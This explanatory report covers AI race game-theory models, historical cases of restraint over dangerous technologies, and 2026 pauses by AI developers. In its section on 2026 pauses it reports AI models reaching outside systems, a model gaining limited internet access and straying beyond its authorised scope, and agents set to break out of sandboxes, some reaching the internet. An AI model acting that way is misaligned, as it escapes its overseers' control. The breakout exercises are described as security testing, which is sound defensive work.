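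So 15 percent is a judgement that lies between survey answers to different questions. The researchers surveyed were also estimating the total danger from advanced AI, whereas the model's figure is only the danger that racing adds. In the model, a state that pauses faces no danger from its own system. If racing added only 5 percent, the thresholds in the worked example would rise from 1.5 to 6.5 and from 7.5 to 27.5, and a state with C = 5 would be in a prisoner's dilemma instead of an assurance game.

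Roussel and colleagues argue that states have come to see losing control as more harmful. They point to open letters by researchers, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards. These are signs of concern, but they don't measure the number the model depends on, which is how much weight a government would give to a catastrophe relative to victory when it had to choose.

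### More teams, more enmity and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) examines how competition affects how much care developers take. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

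A team's payoff is 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. A large value of the parameter μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows any capabilities, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. It also takes an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is

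1 − μ/(*en*)

or zero if μ is at least *en*. More enmity raises the risk because losing hurts more. More teams raise it because each one is less likely to win, and so has less reason to worry about the safety of its own AI.

Information about capabilities raises the risk as well, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows everyone's |
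|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing chooses a safety level that is reasonable on average, while one that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone knows everything, the best team wins, but its safety level can be no higher than Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the next team, so it takes almost no precautions if the two are almost level.

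Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Under those conditions only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. When both enmity and the importance of skill are low, making everyone's capabilities public can be safer than having each team know only its own.

The situation of frontier developers in 2026 is closest to the riskiest column of the table, since public rankings show everyone who is ahead and the leads are small. However, the model assumes that a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival, so it leaves out the care that teams might take if they feared disaster more than defeat. It also assumes that each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do.

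### Pacing over time

Developers can slow down, watch their rivals, and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is what it has built up at those speeds. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, which neither firm can influence.

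There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*.

A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the smaller rate β with its rival's. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β). With a discount rate *r* and a constant hazard λ above the threshold, the value of each future, measured against today's profit, is:

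- joint pacing: 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β))
- joint racing: 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ)

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β), meaning that the danger is at least as large as the growth the firms give up by pacing.

For example, if *g* = 0.5, α − β = 0.10 and *r* = 0.15, all per year, pacing is worth 1/0.10 = 10. At a hazard of 0.03, racing is worth 1/0.08 = 12.5, so the firms are better off racing. At a hazard of 0.08, racing is worth 1/0.13, or about 7.7. Racing and pacing are worth the same at a hazard of 0.05.

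This calculation compares two futures in which both firms behave alike. It doesn't show that either firm would keep to its part, which is what an equilibrium requires. For that, Fudenberg and Koh prove a separate result with three regions:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races alone is guaranteed at least what it would get from joint racing, so neither firm would stay in a pacing arrangement that paid less.
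- From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Even against a rival that always races, a leader gains by holding to the threshold for a while.

The lower cutoff is the same as in the comparison of joint payoffs, but the upper one depends on α itself, which the example has not yet fixed. If α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.10. At a hazard of 0.08, the firms can then get stuck in a race worth 7.7, even though pacing would be just as stable and is worth 10. This is another assurance game, this time between companies. If the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard.

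Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, because the firms then give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.04. Better safety research could therefore make developers more willing to hold back, as well as making their systems less dangerous.

Firms may also get too far ahead of safety research for pacing to be worthwhile. Firms already above the threshold face the hazard while they wait for safety research to catch up. At a hazard of 0.08 in the example, waiting is worthwhile for up to about 2.3 years. If safety research needed longer, both firms would keep racing, even though they would have paced had they started at the threshold.

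### Hidden models and slow news

Fudenberg and Koh represent the models that developers hold back by assuming a fixed delay between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race unnoticed for the whole delay. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the delay, which it keeps while both race.

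Whatever the delay, pacing fails if the hazard is below the lower cutoff and works if it is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing works only up to a maximum delay. With α = 0.20, the maximum is about eight years at a hazard of 0.08, but only about one year at 0.055. Hidden models are therefore most harmful where pacing is only slightly better than racing. These periods would be a tenth as long if the growth, discount and hazard rates were ten times higher, and AI companies' revenues have recently grown far faster than 10 percent a year.

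Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through an embedded evaluator, an outside expert with access similar to an employee's. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, finds instead that information raises the risk. The results differ because the teams in that paper's model can't respond to one another, and can only use what they learn to decide how much safety to sacrifice. When firms can respond, each knows that its rival would see a violation and start racing, so it has less reason to cheat.

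In Fudenberg and Koh's July paper, a firm that stops can't start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and then want to stop too. If firms learn of a stop too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain.

The July paper also considers firms that are unsure whether their rival is a reckless type that will never stop. If the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

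Faster detection doesn't always help. If a firm will soon find out whether its rival has stopped, it is tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops first. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, so a weak monitoring system could be worse than none. Even faster monitoring restores the equilibrium, because a firm then loses very little by stopping first.

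### Two players who each speak with one voice

All of these models except *Racing to the Precipice* have two players. With more players, a developer needs more trust in each rival to hold back. At C = 3 in the worked example, a state had to be 43 percent sure that its rival would hold back. Suppose a developer has five rivals who decide independently, and one of them racing does as much damage as several. To be 43 percent sure that all five will hold back, the developer has to be 84 percent sure of each one. Good monitoring can reduce this problem. Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument for the case where firms see immediately when another stops applies to any number of firms, since each firm that stops prompts the rest to stop.

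The models of states also treat each country as a single decision maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their companies' choices. In the United States, several companies choose for themselves, so the government can't pause development unless it can make them comply. The states could be in an assurance game while the companies inside one of them are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The people who decide whether to race may also have interests that differ from their country's. Roussel and colleagues mention governments that think about the next election. Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power points to a larger conflict of interest. Superintelligence that endangered a country's democracy might still appeal to the few people who would control it, and some of them could be making the decision.

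### Who suffers from a catastrophe

In all of these models a catastrophe harms every player. In the worked example, this discourages a state from pausing when its rival races. Pausing becomes the best reply to a racing rival at C = 7.5. The threshold would be only 3 if a catastrophe harmed only the state that caused it. A state gains less by pausing when the harm is shared, because it is still exposed to its rival's recklessness.

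If the harm falls mainly on people outside the game, both players have less reason to hold back. Suppose the total harm from a catastrophe is 3, but each state suffers only a third of it and ignores the rest. Each then acts as if C were 1 and races, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that care only about their lost profits, and point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. Laws that made developers pay for the harm they cause would also give them more reason to hold back, though no developer could pay for a catastrophe that destroyed it.

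### When the parties disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. But estimates of the risks vary so widely that *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own with sliders. The worked example shows what can happen when the two sides disagree about them.

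Suppose C is 5 for both states. The worried state believes that a racing winner causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15, while the confident state puts the probability at 0.05. The worried state would pause if its rival did. The confident state would do the same only if C exceeded 6.5, so it races whatever its rival does. The worried state foresees this and races too. This happens even if the confident state is wrong about the risk, because its choice depends on what it believes.

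The confident state, though, would also accept an agreement that reliably held both states back, because it expects 0.5 from a mutual pause and only 0.225 from a mutual race. It expects 0.56 from racing alone, so a penalty slightly above 0.06 would keep it from cheating. The two states could sign the same agreement while still disagreeing about the danger. The agreement would have to be binding, because good intentions would be enough only if both states were worried.

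New evidence could also change the game. If the confident state raised its estimate from 5 percent to just above the 6.25 percent threshold, that small change would make it want to pause whenever its rival did. Even a large change may have no effect if it doesn't cross a threshold.

The two states can also end up racing even when they agree. Suppose both accept the 15 percent estimate but each thinks the other believes 5 percent. Each then expects the other to race, so both race. To avoid this, each has to know that the other shares its view. Announcing a view is not very convincing, because a confident state that plans to race has a reason to pretend to be worried. If its rival believes it and pauses, it gets 0.56 instead of 0.225. A state can show its concern more credibly by doing something that would put a state planning to race at a disadvantage, such as letting its rival see what it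 is building.

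## Technologies that were deliberately slowed, and some that were not

From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain tried to protect its industrial lead by banning the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and Parliament repealed the bans once they looked futile, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). That review found no compelling evidence that regulators could have done more than delay the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, and it is doubtful that they could do much more with AI.

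The British bans tried to keep a technology from countries that badly wanted it. Since 1945 governments and scientists have also tried to hold back technologies they controlled themselves, with mixed results. Five of these attempts can be compared by who could restrain the technology, how much anyone gained by breaking the restraint, whether others could detect a breach, whether the same benefit was available another way, and how long the restraint lasted.

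### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to put them under international control. A State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspections would not be enough. The committee wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The agency would spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would be at a great disadvantage if the arrangement collapsed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

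Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as his representative, made the plan tougher before he presented it on 14 June. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* reproduces, he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which no country would be able to veto. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans kept their bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium reserves, and had to show both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing.

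Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune article reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan had effectively failed by early 1947 because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*.

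Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure overdetermined, meaning it had more causes than it needed. Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Many American officials expected the US nuclear monopoly to last many years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed Soviet military secrets. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans.

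Zaidi and Dafoe think two equally strong powers might have found a fair bargain more easily. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a clear lead can make restraint easier, but the leader in that model fears a catastrophe from its own system. The Americans had no such fear of their own bombs, and they needed an agreement that both sides would accept at every stage.

The superpowers later agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports one explanation, that by then each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained by keeping the bomb from everyone else.

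### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It lacks the strict enforcement that Baruch demanded. It has no inspectors, and a country that suspects another of cheating can only complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

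These terms were easy to accept. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed too, but then expanded its programme. From the mid-1970s much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made civilian medicines. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat.

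American officials suspected a breach but couldn't prove it. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the convention took effect. Former Soviet scientists have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could have shown them otherwise.

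Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating inspection rules, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would miss violations while exposing commercial secrets and biodefence work. The Soviet Union had similar fears about inspectors in 1946.

### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, and poorer countries got ten more years.

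The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once at least eleven countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had joined, so no country had to make cuts while most of the others carried on. It took effect in January 1989. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and they stopped exporting to non-members from 1993. Non-members that could show they had made the same cuts were exempt. These rules penalized countries that didn't make the cuts, whereas in most competitions the disadvantage falls on those that hold back.

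The agreement also had favourable conditions. A few companies produced most CFCs, and they could develop and sell replacements. Members later tightened the cuts into a complete phase-out, and every UN member state has joined. Anyone can measure CFCs in the air, but even so, one breach took about six years to discover. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after a crackdown there.

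### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Scientists have also held back without any treaty. In July 1974 eleven American researchers, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter about recombinant DNA, or DNA joined from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied, although no law required it.

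Biologists had little to gain by breaking the moratorium, because their rewards come mainly from publishing first, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. The moratorium was also short. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, though they kept a few off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into binding guidelines for the laboratories it funded. It began to relax them in 1978 as no evidence of harm appeared.

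By then the research had commercial value. Genentech, founded in 1976, competed with university teams to make human insulin in bacteria. The guidelines did not bind private companies, and they placed fewer restrictions on synthetic DNA, which Genentech used. In 1977 a university team in San Francisco admitted that it had used genetic material before the NIH had certified it. This history fits the claim in Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Still, most companies followed the NIH rules voluntarily, so commercial competition weakened the restraint without ending it.

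### Heritable genome editing, before and after 2018

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, so that the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, made this much easier after 2012. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for a pregnancy until the method was safe and had broad public support. Many countries already prohibited the practice.

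In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but gave no public warning. After the announcement, researchers around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made the practice a specific crime.

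In March 2019 Paul Berg joined seventeen other scientists and ethicists in calling for a moratorium on heritable gene editing. The only confirmed birth of a gene-edited child since then is the third from He Jiankui's experiment. There is little demand, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. That could change, since an American start-up, Preventive, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether heritable editing can be made safe.

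### The cases compared

| | Who could restrain it | Gain from breaking ranks | Could others see a breach? | Another way to get the benefit | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The American and Soviet governments | Very large: the most powerful weapon of the time | Only through inspections that Stalin opposed | None | It never began |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Governments | Doubtful, but large in Soviet eyes | Rarely | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Since 1975, with a secret Soviet breach into the early 1990s |
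| Montreal Protocol | Governments and a few producers | Small: outsiders lost trade | Yes, after some years | Replacement chemicals | Since 1989 |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists and their funders | Moderate: publishing first, and later profit | Usually, on publication | Safer versions of the experiments | Seven months, then rules that became looser |
| Heritable editing | Governments, scientists and clinics | Small: mainly fame | Usually only after a birth | Embryo screening | Since 2015, with a breach in 2018 |

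Restraint lasted longest where people could get most of the benefit another way. It failed where a government could hide what it was doing and believed its security depended on the technology. But five cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since these are among the best known.

### Research on technologies that people gave up

AI Impacts has looked for such cases more systematically. A "resisted technological temptation", as defined in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, is a situation in which an actor could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about harm that would not directly affect that actor. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three candidates, which AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises:

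- Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a thousandth of the cost. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research.
- Nuclear power is illegal in some countries and expensive in others. Safety oversight has made American plants about ten times as costly to build.
- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month. The first such trial began only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

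AI Impacts concludes that social norms can hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulation supports them. A regulator gets blamed for approving something that goes wrong but gets little credit for approving something that goes well, so it has reason to be cautious. Restricting use can also slow development, because companies that build few nuclear reactors don't learn how to build them cheaply. But norms can collapse quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

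The summary also gives a good reason to doubt these cases. Society would gain a great deal from earlier vaccines or a cooler planet, but companies may not have been strongly tempted to pursue them, because it isn't clear that any company could have collected much of that gain.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has listed about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which he says need further analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he notes that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

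Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is. They are more likely to remember the weapons that countries built than the ones that countries abandoned. They may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even if its developers gave it up because of the risks.

A researcher who looks for restraint can just as easily make the opposite error and count technologies that failed for ordinary reasons. Maas suggests, for example, that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because buyers considered petrol cars more masculine, but batteries were also poor. He acknowledges that cost or doubts about feasibility explain some of his cases, and that only a few clearly reflect concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure. His list disproves the claim that people always build whatever looks valuable, but it can't show how often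 restraint succeeds, because nobody has counted all the tempting technologies that people went on to build.

### How AI differs

AI companies can sell each improved model, so they profit long before anyone reaches superintelligence. Verfassungsblog lists a lack of profitable intermediate steps, public aversion and control by a single institution among the conditions that made past restraint easier. All of these appear weaker or absent for AI. AI Impacts also expects companies to capture more of AI's value than they could have from geoengineering or nuclear power.

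Military use makes the incentive even stronger. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can retaliate, whereas the military value of AI has no obvious limit. The danger of AI may also be harder to recognise. The world had seen nuclear weapons destroy two cities before Baruch made his speech, while the evidence for accident risks from advanced AI is more theoretical.

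There is also less time to restrain AI. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and more than two between the report of the ozone hole and the signing. If a breach of an AI agreement went undetected for as long as the rise in CFC emissions, a violator that started only months behind the leader could have reached superintelligence by the time anyone noticed. A single breach might also be enough to cause disaster. AI Impacts observes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, but one sufficiently powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. By that standard, He Jiankui's one experiment would mean that restraint had failed completely.

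The main difference between AI and earlier technologies that favours restraint is the supply of chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, sees this dependence as a significant source of leverage in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes tracking chip production so that new chips go only to monitored data centres, which would need an international agreement.

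Chips are easier to count than lines of code, but they have many uses, so a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that updates a search engine. Chips that a developer already owns also keep working after the supply of new ones stops.

### Substitution and binding mechanisms

Both weapons cases support the premise that if one actor holds back, another will take its place. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb while it negotiated over the American ones, and it expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own. By contrast, when biologists postponed their experiments in 1974, nobody is known to have taken their place. The premise therefore holds only when a rival wants the technology, can develop it, and expects to benefit, as is the case with AI today.

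A substitute may also be less effective, and this could be true of AI. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was in the West, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*.

The Montreal Protocol had a binding mechanism, which AI lacks. The treaty took effect only once enough countries had joined. Atmospheric measurements could expose cheating, and countries that stayed out lost trade. The two weapons cases show how hard such a mechanism is to build. The Biological Weapons Convention won broad support without inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it for years. Baruch insisted on strict control and got no treaty. An AI agreement would need checks strong enough to expose a breach within months, yet limited enough that rival governments would admit inspectors.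 Access to chips could provide the leverage that trade provided for CFCs, but only while a few suppliers control it and their governments are willing to cut off a violator.

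## Can a developer slow down by itself?

A developer needs no treaty and nobody's permission to hold back its own work. Such unilateral restraint takes four forms:

- Withholding a release keeps a finished model from the public. The developer still has the model and can use it to build the next one.
- Pausing a kind of training stops part of the work on current models. Most pauses in 2026 affected reinforcement learning (RL), the part of post-training in which the developer rewards a model's successes.
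- Postponing the next model moves back the pre-training run that would begin a new generation.
- Giving up the aim means no longer trying to build superintelligence.

In 2026, no frontier developer gave up the aim of building superintelligence, but two described conditions under which they would. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that they would rather abandon superintelligence than lose human control, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei wrote the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

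### What developers held back in 2026

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the information about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed it in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*.

| Announced or reported | What the developer held back | Trigger | Length | What continued | What rivals released |
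|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: wide release of Claude Mythos Preview | Strong hacking skills, with safeguards unfinished | About four months, February to June | Use by selected partners for cyber defence | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| 18 August | OpenAI: some RL on its latest models, and its largest planned RL run | The July break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks; the largest run until 28 August | The launch of GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, to selected partners |
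| 31 August | Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Followed tests in which its models had reached outside systems | Several weeks | Other training | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, to 1 October | Tests in which agents tried to break out | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
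| 28 September | OpenAI: the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Indefinite | Development of GPT-6.2 Astra, released 17 November | Google's first widely released Gemini 4 model |
| 30 November | Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | A stricter standard, not an incident | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller research projects | GPT-6.2 Astra and three Gemini 4 models, all in November |

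OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had found further flaws in a separate review, but had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them.

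Anthropic had disclosed its delay five weeks before Amodei's essay. In its filing for a share listing on 26 October, it told investors that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In the essay, Amodei added alignment as a second reason.

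Amodei also announced measures beyond the training delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of another, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

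### Whether the frontier moved

Withholding a release does not directly change when anyone first reaches a capability, because the developer has already reached it. Anthropic, for example, had a Mythos-class model in February but waited four months to release it. Amodei disclosed the wait in October while defending his company's record (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

The wait did change who could use the model. Anthropic's partners could strengthen their defences before attackers got access to the same skills. This steering had a real but temporary benefit, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump in hacking ability by April. Withholding a release can do little to slow others. By Amodei's account, which Futurism dismisses as mythologizing, he decided in the summer of 2022 that Anthropic would not release a powerful model. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and set off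 the commercial race anyway.

OpenAI's training pauses could have delayed progress at the frontier only slightly. Even if OpenAI was in the lead, the September pause could have caused a delay of at most 11 days, or less if a rival was fewer than 11 days behind. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began. OpenAI paused to fix a security problem and resumed training as soon as it had repaired its defences. It did not try to hold capabilities at a level that safety research could handle.

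Six weeks is longer, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated its effect with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median delay of only two or three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The exact number deserves little confidence because it depends on a forecast of how AI research will become automated. But a small delay is plausible, because Anthropic's researchers kept working and SemiAnalysis estimates that pre-training takes only a small share of the leading companies' compute by late 2026.

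For 14 days after training a model that advances its capabilities, Anthropic will not use the model to develop more powerful successors, though it may use it for safety work. This rule is less conspicuous than postponing a training run, but it may matter more because it adds a delay with every new model. Lifland's group estimates that following the rule throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For now, Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

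The 2026 pauses therefore probably delayed the frontier by days or a few weeks in total. They may have set the two companies back less relative to each other than the table suggests. In a LessWrong comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic's planned delay. But nobody had arranged for the delays to match, and Google did not join in. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

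### Whether anyone can check a pause

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Another LessWrong commenter suspected that the company had finished pre-training one set of models and needed the compute for post-training, which would make the "pause" part of a normal cycle.

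Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did delay work. A false statement in a share filing carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Employees would also know if the delay was fake, and one of them might tell the press. But this evidence doesn't establish how much work Anthropic delayed, which a rival would need to know when deciding whether to slow down in return.

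Slowing down also costs a developer money. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. A developer that skipped a whole generation would soon be selling products customers no longer wanted. A six-week delay to a model not yet on sale costs far less, especially as Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 during the delay.

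### Rivals in the developers' written promises

OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, though OpenAI would work out the details case by case.

If OpenAI kept its promise to help a safety-conscious rival that was ahead, that rival would have one fewer competitor and could take more time. But OpenAI decides for itself which rivals are safety-conscious, and it has not publicly applied the promise to any of them. The promise also doesn't cover careless rivals, the kind people usually cite as their reason for racing.

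In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

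The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous capability elsewhere. But if several developers reason this way, each can treat another's weaker safeguards as a reason to weaken its own. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than a rival limits how far it could follow that rival, but does not stop the general standard from falling.

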